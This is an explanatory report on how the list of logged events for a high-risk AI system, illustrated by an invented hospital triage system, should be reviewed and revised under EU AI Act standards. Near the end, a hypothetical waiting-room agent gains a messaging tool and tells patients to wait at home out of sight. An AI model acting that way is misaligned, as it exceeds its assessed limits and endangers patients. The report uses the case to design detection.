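The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more explicit rule in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. In Revision 5 (2020), control AU-2 has five parts. An organisation has to:

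1. identify the types of events that its system can log
2. coordinate with others in the organisation who need information from the log
3. specify which types to log, and how often or in which situations
4. give a rationale for why the selection is adequate for investigating incidents afterwards
5. review and update the selection at a frequency that the organisation sets.

In Revision 4, the review was a separate enhancement that NIST's baselines required only for moderate- and high-impact systems. Revision 5 moved it into the control itself, so the baseline for low-impact systems now includes it.

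The control lets the organisation choose how often to review its selection of events, so it could choose once every ten years. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, instead requires its participants to review the selection annually and whenever the threat environment changes.

NIST wrote AU-2 for security and privacy. A reviewer looking for intruders may never ask whether ill patients are waiting too long, so the triage team could follow the control exactly and still miss its main hazard. The procedure is still useful for hazard analysis, especially the second part, which would take the team to the wards and the complaints office before it settled the list.

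ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Its control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to decide in which phases of the life cycle to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The accompanying guidance suggests logging the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. The control does not require anyone to review these choices.

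Other parts of ISO/IEC 42001 could prompt a review of the event list. Organisations must assess AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and they must conduct internal audits and management reviews. But a hospital supplier could do all of this for years without reviewing the list, unless someone put it on the agenda.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 would not establish compliance with the AI Act either. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the standard's 2023 edition was in a European enquiry for direct adoption, but that the standards bodies did not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

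In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks a company seeking approval to identify the data it needs to record for a continuous safety assessment. The company sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, then uses the data to check that its design assumptions still hold. This is close to Leveson's method of monitoring assumptions. A hypothetical target for the triage system is that staff repeat 95% of measurements on time, with a threshold of 90% and an evaluation period of one month.

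EASA's approach gives a team a good reason to revisit its list, because a new assumption needs new data. It is weaker on assumptions that nobody wrote down, because those have no threshold to cross. The concept paper is guidance, and its objectives could change because EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Who reassesses | When | On what evidence | With what record |
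|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1, clause 5.3.2 | Probably the provider | "Continually" | Not in the free sample | Not in the free sample |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | The provider, by implication | When the risk changes, by implication | The risk assessment | Justified criteria in the technical documentation |
| prEN 18228, clause 12 | The provider | Regularly, and at once if safety requires it | Information from before and after release | The risk management file |
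| NIST SP 800-53, AU-2 | The organisation responsible for the system | At a frequency it sets | The needs of investigators and other users of the log | A rationale for the selection |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation that runs the management system | At planned intervals and after significant changes, for risks in general | Risk assessments and audits | Documented results |
| EASA concept paper | The company seeking approval | In evaluation periods it defines | Data from service, compared with thresholds | Targets, thresholds and periods |

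The largest practical difference between AU-2 and the European drafts is who does the work. The organisation that operates a system usually carries out AU-2, while the European drafts address the provider. In the triage example, the hospital is best placed to notice that nurses have started asking for proposals early, but only the provider can make the software record it. A provider that reviews the list alone may be relying on outdated information about how the hospital uses the system. The hospital could agree to report every change in how staff use the system, and the provider could agree to answer each report with a decision about the list.

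A rationale for the current selection explains why each event is on the list, but it does not prove that anyone has reviewed the list since. The record also needs the date of each review, the evidence the reviewers examined and their decision, even if they changed nothing. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether an unchanged list has been reviewed since release.

### Fixed dates or reviews prompted by events?

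AU-2 on its own produces reviews at fixed intervals. The main argument for them is that they do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. When the night-shift nurses started asking for proposals before typing their notes, the change raised no alarm, so a review triggered only by alarms would not have happened until someone was injured. Scheduled reviews are also easy to audit and hard for a busy team to justify skipping.

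The longer the team waits between reviews, the more evidence it loses. Suppose 50 patients arrive each night, and a new gap is equally likely to open on any day. If the team reviews the list once a year, a gap will stay open for six months on average, during which about 9,100 night patients will arrive. If it reviews the list every quarter, the average falls to about six and a half weeks and about 2,300 patients. Both figures assume that the reviewers spot the gap at the first review after it opens.

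The interval between reviews should be shorter than the log retention period, or the team should save a sample of cases for the review. If the hospital keeps its logs for only the six months that the AI Act requires, half of the year's entries will be gone by the time of an annual review, and the reviewers will not be able to compare winter with summer.

Fixed reviews can also become a formality, especially when the last three found nothing. They are poorly timed for sudden changes. If the provider replaces the triage model in February, a December review does little for patients who arrive in March.

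A review prompted by an event can begin the next day, while staff still remember what happened. It also addresses a specific question, such as why no trigger fired for a patient with the wrong cuff. When a system changes every few weeks, prompted reviews focus effort on the parts that changed.

Their weakness is that they depend on the source of the prompt. If it comes from the log, only events already on the list can prompt a review. If it comes from complaints, patients who do not complain will never prompt one. Gradual change can also go unnoticed if each month is compared only with the one before.

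FedRAMP's combination of yearly reviews and reviews prompted by events is therefore better than either alone, and the risk assessments in ISO/IEC 42001 follow a similar pattern. A prompted review can be limited to the case that caused it, but the scheduled review should be used to look for problems that didn't prompt one, for example by giving an outsider ten ordinary night-time cases to reconstruct. None of these texts includes evidence that one interval works better than another, and the quarterly review in the triage example is a guess that the team would have to adjust.

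### What changed between drafts

The international logging standard began with a very different idea, a technical log format with machine-readable schemas. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a standard of the same title that the British standards body put online, called for this format, working from the November 2022 draft of the AI Act. The proposer accepted that a system's specific risks were relevant to logging, but wrote that logging "based on the actual risks is not possible" and suggested making the format extensible.

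The 2025 draft reversed this position. It calls risk the primary driver for the monitoring and control that logging makes possible, and its example log format is in an annex that contains no requirements. The change made reassessment much more important. A provider could fill in the same fields of a fixed format for ten years, but one whose list depends on risk has reason to reconsider which events to log whenever a new hazard appears.

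The early proposal had advantages that the later draft lost. Common fields would have let a provider combine logs from many hospitals and let an auditor check by machine whether entries were complete. The proposal also noted that logs from past operation may be relevant when a provider reassesses a system after a substantial modification. A team that has changed its event list several times will find it harder to compare old logs with new ones, because an event missing from the first year's log may have occurred that year without being recorded.

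The European draft, by contrast, became narrower. The scope of an early version, which CEN members received under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight", included a whole framework for trustworthy AI, with a method for adapting general requirements to particular sectors and applications. By February 2026, according to ETUC, the draft covered the three subjects in its title, and the scope no longer mentioned such a method. The May 2026 version covers only logging and is "not specific to any particular sector".

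Portail Qualité now lists transparency and human oversight as separate parts. This could make the logging part easier to finish, but a nurse's correction is both an event to log and an act of oversight. If the parts are published at different times, a provider may have to reassess such events twice. The loss of the adaptation method also affects timing, because a hospital whose staff change shifts three times a day may need to review its list more often than an employer that uses AI to sort applications once a year.

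### Comments and criticism from the enquiries

The public record contains very little about what commenters thought of clause 5.3.2. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for comments on the draft, reports nine comments but does not show their text. This count doesn't measure interest, because BSI also accepts comments by email. ETUC notes that all ongoing standards projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

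More is known about the neighbouring drafts on quality management and risk management. The committee held internal ballots on them in June 2025, and both drafts received "a substantial number of comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The quality management draft then failed its public enquiry. ETUC reports that too few countries were in favour, that they represented too small a share of the population, and that the draft drew 1,288 comments, which the committee planned to work through at a five-day meeting in March 2026.

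A failed enquiry need not delay a standard for years. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, the finished version of that draft, in the EU's Official Journal. It is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, and the logging draft refers to it.

A negative enquiry result may even be better for someone who objects to clause 5.3.2, because the committee would have to deal with the objections before going further. CEN and CENELEC's exceptional measure, which leaves comments for the next version, applies only if the enquiry is positive. A commenter who asked for a maximum interval between reviews might therefore have to wait for a second edition if most countries approve the first.

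DIN, the German standards institute, later took comments on the feedback loop during its enquiry on the German and English version of *AI Risk Management*, which ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Its edition of the draft costs at least €173.40. That is trivial for a company that sells triage software, but a patients' group that wants to know how providers will have to respond to complaints may hesitate to buy it.

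Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process for developing EU standards for AI, and asked for the minutes of the working group that drafts prEN 18228. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to secure more transparency from the organisations that develop these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

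The criticism is especially strong for reassessment, because patients, nurses and their representatives are among the people most likely to notice an event that a provider has missed, and they have had little chance to comment on when providers should ask them. Committee members do have a reason for confidentiality, since experts may concede a point more readily if their employers' competitors cannot read about it. But that is a stronger reason to withhold the minutes than to withhold the text of a clause on which the public could comment.

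The timetable leaves little time for another round. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the Commission's register lists its request for the AI standards as expiring on 28 February 2027. CEN plans to publish the risk management standard one month after that date and the logging standard three months after, so the Commission will have to extend the request or CEN will have to publish sooner.

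## How is the list revised when the system or its use changes?

The provider has to decide in advance which changes should trigger a review of the event list between scheduled reviews. Safety engineers face the same problem with hazard logs, their records of hazards and safeguards. The UK Ministry of Defence has detailed rules for keeping a hazard log current, and most of them also suit an event list.

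### What should prompt a revision?

Under the ministry's rules, a project generally updates its hazard log whenever:

- someone identifies a relevant hazard or potential accident, either through formal analysis or because the design, a procedure or the operating environment has changed
- a relevant incident occurs, perhaps during a test or demonstration
- more information about known hazards, incidents or accidents comes to light, or someone creates or reissues a safety document

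A new model version, data source or tool changes the design, and a new group of users changes the operating environment. A safeguard can change through the design or through a procedure, for example if the hospital stops asking a second nurse to check low priorities. Changes in procedure are easy to overlook because they can happen without any change to the software, as when the night-shift nurses in the triage example started asking for proposals early.

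*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, sorts changes into four layers: the model, the surrounding system with its tools and data sources, the safeguards, and the organisation. The organisational layer includes changes to human oversight and to who is responsible for post-market monitoring. Schnurr proposes the layers to help decide whether a change affects legal compliance, but a team could also use them as a checklist when revising its event list.

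A list may need revising even if the system it covers stays the same. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from several suppliers. One system rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with tighter alert thresholds for those rated high-risk. The first supplier then recalibrates its model on a larger group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the ward system's alerts may get worse although nobody has changed its software. A team can prepare by noting beside each trigger which outside data it depends on and asking the suppliers of that data to announce their updates.

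### The second version of the triage list

Fourteen months after launch, the provider of the invented triage system replaces the model that ranks patients. The new model reads a summary of the nurse's notes, written by another company's language model, instead of the notes themselves. At the same time, a children's hospital starts using the system, and the provider adds a safeguard that prevents the software from proposing a priority until certain readings have arrived. These include blood pressure for most patients, but for toddlers, whose blood pressure the children's hospital does not routinely measure, they are heart rate and breathing rate.

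The team repeats the hazard analysis with these changes included and writes version 2 of the list. All figures are invented.

| Event | Change in version 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse adds to the notes after the software has proposed a priority | Added | Reveals proposals made without full notes, as on the night shift |
| Summary leaves out a warning symptom that is in the notes | Added | The ranking model no longer reads the notes themselves |
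| Supplier reports a different language model from the one the provider tested | Added | The summaries may have changed |
| Software refuses to propose a priority | Added | Shows how often the new safeguard delays patients |
| Nurse types in a reading by hand after a refusal | Added | She may have made up the value to get past the refusal |
| No proposal appears within the expected time | Limit rises from 5 to 15 seconds | Writing the summary takes time |
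| Repeat measurements become overdue | Limit stays at 30 minutes for adults, but is 15 for children | The team judges that ill children can get worse faster |
| Later measurements are much worse than earlier ones | New comparison, and a separate score for children | A heart rate of 140 is normal for a baby but alarming in an adult at rest |
| Readings arrive from a type of monitor that the provider has not assessed | Kept, although it has never fired | The children's hospital may use other monitors |
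| Software proposes a priority; nurse confirms or changes it; a reading arrives after her decision | Kept | Still needed to calculate rates and explain harm |
| Blood pressure reading is missing when the software proposes a priority | Retired | The safeguard prevents it in most patients, and it is normal in toddlers |

The software looks for missing symptoms by searching the notes for phrases such as "chest pain" and checking whether the summary contains them too. This is quick but crude, because it can flag a summary that rightly leaves out "no chest pain". The entries therefore go to a weekly review instead of interrupting nurses.

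The hospital also has to keep each summary, because an investigator who regenerated it might not get the text that the ranking model used. The hospital stores the summary in the patient's record and logs only a reference to it.

Fourteen months without an entry is a weak reason to drop the unassessed-monitor event from the list. The provider tested the system with certain monitors, and other monitors could still make its rankings unreliable. Keeping the event takes almost no work because it produces no entries to review.

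Retiring the event for missing blood pressure loses little information, because every entry for a proposal already contains the patient's vital signs. Anyone who doubts the safeguard can search those entries. The team still waits to retire the event until tests have shown that the refusal works. The ministry similarly recommends keeping hazards open until the project has confirmed that all the measures against them are complete.

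The trigger for gradual changes in patients' ages also needs revising. The original hospital sees 100,000 patients a year and the children's hospital 40,000. Combining them raises the share of patients under 40 from 50% to 64%, which gives a population stability index of 0.08. The trigger's threshold is 0.1, so it would have recorded nothing when the 40,000 children joined. The index is this low because the youngest age group runs from birth to 39. If the team separates patients under 16, who made up 5% of the reference data, the index for the same patients rises to 0.60. The team adopts the extra group and gives each hospital its own reference data.

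### Comparing entries from before and after a change

When the team starts logging a new event, it has no earlier counts to compare with, so it cannot tell whether 60 summaries with a missing symptom in the first month is typical. It can get a baseline by having the language model summarise last year's notes, which the hospital has kept. This method does not work for notes that nurses added after a proposal, because nobody recorded when the nurses typed them.

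*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, gives the general rule that old logs are enough if they cover and record every input that the changed system reads. Otherwise, the organisation using the agent has to run the new version from saved states or accept a range of possible outcomes. Long tasks make this harder because the new version can depart from the log at any step. If a new version of the waiting-room agent had an independent 95% chance of matching the old one at each step, only about 36% of its 20-step runs would match the log to the end (0.95^20).

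Changing a threshold breaks the comparison in another way. In version 1, the trigger for a worsening patient was a rise of at least three points from the previous early warning score. The team planned to measure the rise from the patient's first score instead. Before switching, it ran both triggers side by side for a month, with only the old one alerting staff.

| Trigger that fired | Patients in the month |
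|---|---|
| Both | 80 |
| Only the old one | 8 |
| Only the new one | 50 |

The team ran the old and new triggers together for a month. The old trigger fired for 88 patients, close to the 90 of the month before, which showed that little had changed. The new trigger found 130 patients, and if the team had switched without running both, that number would have looked like a sudden rise in deterioration.

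The comparison also revealed a fault in the plan. The eight patients whom the new trigger missed had improved and then relapsed. One patient's score went from 5 to 2 and back to 5, and the trigger missed her because this was no worse than her first score. Version 2 therefore compares each score with the patient's lowest earlier score. This change covers all 138 patients and may find others.

A month is too short to compare triggers for rare events. If the hospital has kept the scores, the team can often avoid a longer wait by calculating how often a new trigger would have fired in any past month.

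Each revision of the list gets a new version number, and every log entry includes the number of the version in force. A date alone would not identify the rules that applied, because hospitals may install the same update weeks apart. Each version also has a start date, so an investigator can tell whether a type of event is missing from a month's log because it did not occur or because it was not being recorded.

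The ministry's rules for hazards also work well for retired events. When a hazard is no longer relevant, the project closes it with a justification instead of deleting it. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a shorter guide on the ministry's safety website, suggests a status field to show, for example, whether a record is new or awaiting confirmation of its safety measures. One administrator can edit the hazard log, and everyone else can normally only read it. A journal records the entries and refers to the relevant analyses and meeting minutes.

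The ministry also warns that a strict record of changes can make badly defined hazards very hard to reorganise later. The triage team would have the same problem if version 1 had contained an event called "patient problem", because dozens of unrelated entries would share that name.

### Triggers that stop working without an error

An update can stop a trigger from working without producing an error. In version 1, the triage software compared each monitor's device code with a list of codes that the provider had assessed. The new version replaces unknown codes with "standard monitor" before the comparison, because a programmer wanted to prevent crashes. The trigger still runs, but it can no longer detect an unknown monitor. The log looks the same as before the update because the trigger had never fired.

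Counting log entries reveals a broken trigger only when the event is common. If a trigger fired 40 times a week before an update and not once in the week after, it has almost certainly stopped working. But a working trigger that fires once a month on average has a 37% chance of producing no entries in a given month, and about a 5% chance of producing none in three months.

The team therefore keeps a set of planted cases, which are fictitious patients, each with a list of the log entries it should produce. After every update, software runs these cases on a test copy of the system. One patient's readings come from a monitor with an invented code, and a missing entry for that patient reveals the fault before release. Other planted patients should produce no warning, so the test can also find triggers that fire too often.

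A test copy may have different settings from a hospital's live system. Hospital staff can check for this by sending a clearly labelled test patient through the live system at a quiet time. The software has to leave this patient out of the waiting list and the statistics.

Models bought from a supplier need more frequent tests, because the supplier can change them at any time. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research tool for auditing AI agents. TRACE records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the supplier reported, because the requested name may not always refer to the same underlying model. But the reported name could also stay the same when the model changes. To detect such a change, the triage team could send the language model 50 fictitious notes every night and count the summaries that keep the warning symptom. A fall from the usual 49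 to 41 would be too large to attribute to chance.

### How the hospital and the provider divide the work

Since only the provider can alter the logging, the hospital has to tell the provider about the changes it notices. According to Schnurr, the AI Act largely does not specify how the two should keep each other informed. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and it is unclear how far providers must monitor what their customers do. The hospital and the provider would therefore have to agree in their contract on how to share this information.

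The ministry's rules cover a similar situation. When a project team finds a hazard that another team is responsible for, it tells the person in charge there and records that it has done so. Each safety measure also has a named owner, such as the contractor for a design change or the user for a change in procedure.

In the triage example, suppose a senior nurse notices that colleagues are requesting proposals before typing their notes. The hospital reports this to the provider the same day. Until the software can log these cases, nurses mark them on a paper sheet. The provider has ten working days to add an event, decline with a reason or ask for more information. After the provider releases the new trigger, the hospital keeps using the paper sheet for another week and compares it with the log. If the sheet has 30 cases and the log has 12, the trigger needs more work.

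The provider also has duties to the hospitals. It can see patterns across several hospitals that would be too faint to notice in one, and it must warn hospitals before removing an event from the list. Otherwise, a nurse in charge who watches those entries on a screen would see the count drop to zero and could think the event had stopped happening.

The triage provider in turn depends on the language model's supplier. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* notes that a company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model is responsible for the system's compliance, but may struggle to get the technical information needed to prove it. The provider could ask for advance notice of model changes, and for access to the old version while it runs the planted cases on the new one.

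### Recognising a substantial modification

Some changes require a new conformity assessment as well as a new event list. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification creates a legally new system, which needs its own assessment. Providers have to look for such modifications as part of post-market monitoring.

The children's hospital is the clearest case here, because *Update Opacity* (2026) gives a new target population as one example of a change to a system's intended purpose. If the original assessment covered only adults, the provider would probably need a new one before the hospital used the system for children. If a hospital started using the system for children without telling anyone, the patients' ages in the log could reveal it.

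It is harder to decide whether the new models count as substantial modifications. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a strict test based on a digest of the system's configuration, a short code that changes whenever the configuration does. Any change to the digest would count as a substantial modification. Software can apply this rule automatically, but correcting a spelling mistake in the language model's instructions could then require a new conformity assessment.

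Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications, because a broad definition would discourage providers from improving their systems. To prevent abuse, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE's series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrower definition, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper.

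Such a check has to compare each version with the one that went through the conformity assessment. Suppose the triage provider instead compares each update with the version before it, and accepts the update if the share of seriously ill patients ranked too low rises by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Eight updates could then raise that share from 4.0% to 6.4% without any of them breaking the rule.

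The two proposals work better together. A digest can ensure that every software change produces a log entry, and people can then judge which changes are substantial. But the digest cannot detect changes outside the configuration, such as new habits among nurses or an update to another supplier's system.

AI agents can change without a new release. Suppose the waiting-room agent gains access to a text-messaging tool and starts telling low-priority patients that they can wait at home, where nobody can observe them. To detect such changes, the software could compare the agent's tools with the catalogue from the conformity assessment and log an entry as soon as a new one becomes available. Comparing names is not enough, because a tool called "cancel reminder" might cancel one reminder today and all of a patient's reminders after an update. TRACE records the full definition of every tool for each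 run, and the triage provider could do the same.

Edits to an agent's text files can also change what it does. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes how agents change as people add or refine skill files and as memory files grow. It also presents a way to estimate shifts in an agent's traits from the differences between successive versions of its skill files. A hospital could start more simply by logging every edit to these files, with the old and new text.

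In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the January 2026 working drafts of the European standards did not cover agents that connect to tools outside their original catalogue, or agents whose accumulated memory takes them beyond what the provider assessed. They concluded that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

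The log can show that an agent gained a tool, when it first used the tool and what happened next. Whether adding the tool was a substantial modification also depends on what the provider foresaw in its assessment, and the log does not record that. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, Schnurr reported that the AI Office was still developing them.

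### How developers maintain logging in practice

Studies of software projects show that developers often revise their logging but seldom follow a plan. *Characterizing Logging Practices in Open-Source Software* (Yuan, Park and Zhou, 2012) examined the revision histories of Apache, OpenSSH, PostgreSQL and Squid, and found that 18% of all revisions changed existing logging code. Two-thirds of these changes kept the logging consistent with other code being changed at the same time. The other third were afterthoughts, in which developers corrected log messages they had not got right earlier. Over a third of the 14,771 messages had at least one such correction.

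| What developers changed as an afterthought | Share of 9,076 changes |
|---|---|
| The text of the message | 45% |
| The data recorded with it | 27% |
| Its level of importance | 26% |
| Its position in the code, including deletions | 2% |

Of the sampled text changes, 39% corrected messages that no longer matched the program. The OpenSSH developers, for example, renamed a function but left the old name in a log message, which later confused them while investigating a failure. The triage team could make the same mistake if it changed the early warning score but kept the old name in its entries.

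The researchers suspected that developers rarely delete messages because nobody has documented what the messages are for. An event list that gives a reason for each event would address this. The study did not cover newly added messages, so it does not show how often developers find that an event is missing. The four programs it examined are also conventional server software.

There is less evidence on AI software. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023) examined 110 projects on GitHub and found less logging than earlier studies had found in Java, Android and C/C++ applications. *ReLog* (2026) traced the histories of ten software projects and found that developers had changed more than 20% of log statements at least once. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) observes that developers typically extend logging as they encounter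 failures rather than designing it in advance. In a hospital, that approach would mean adding some events to the list only after patients had been harmed.

AI agents now write much of the code that has to contain the triggers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 sets of code changes by agents with 3,276 by people. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58% of the projects. Among the sets that changed logging, 77% of the agents' and 82% of the people's had their logging edited again before the work was finished. People made 72.5% of these later edits to the agents' logging.

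Written instructions had little visible effect. Of the 1,308 agent contributions with available instructions, only 61 had any about logging. The paper's headline figure, that agents failed to follow such requests 67% of the time, is based on just 15 contributions. Agents followed instructions to add logging less often when these were in project-wide files (3 of 36), although some agents may never have received those files. The agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may do better.

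Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks that block code with inadequate logging. Checking that a log statement exists would not be enough for the triage system, because the update disabled the trigger for unassessed monitors but left its log statement in place. The provider would have to block any release in which a planted patient fails to produce the expected log entry.
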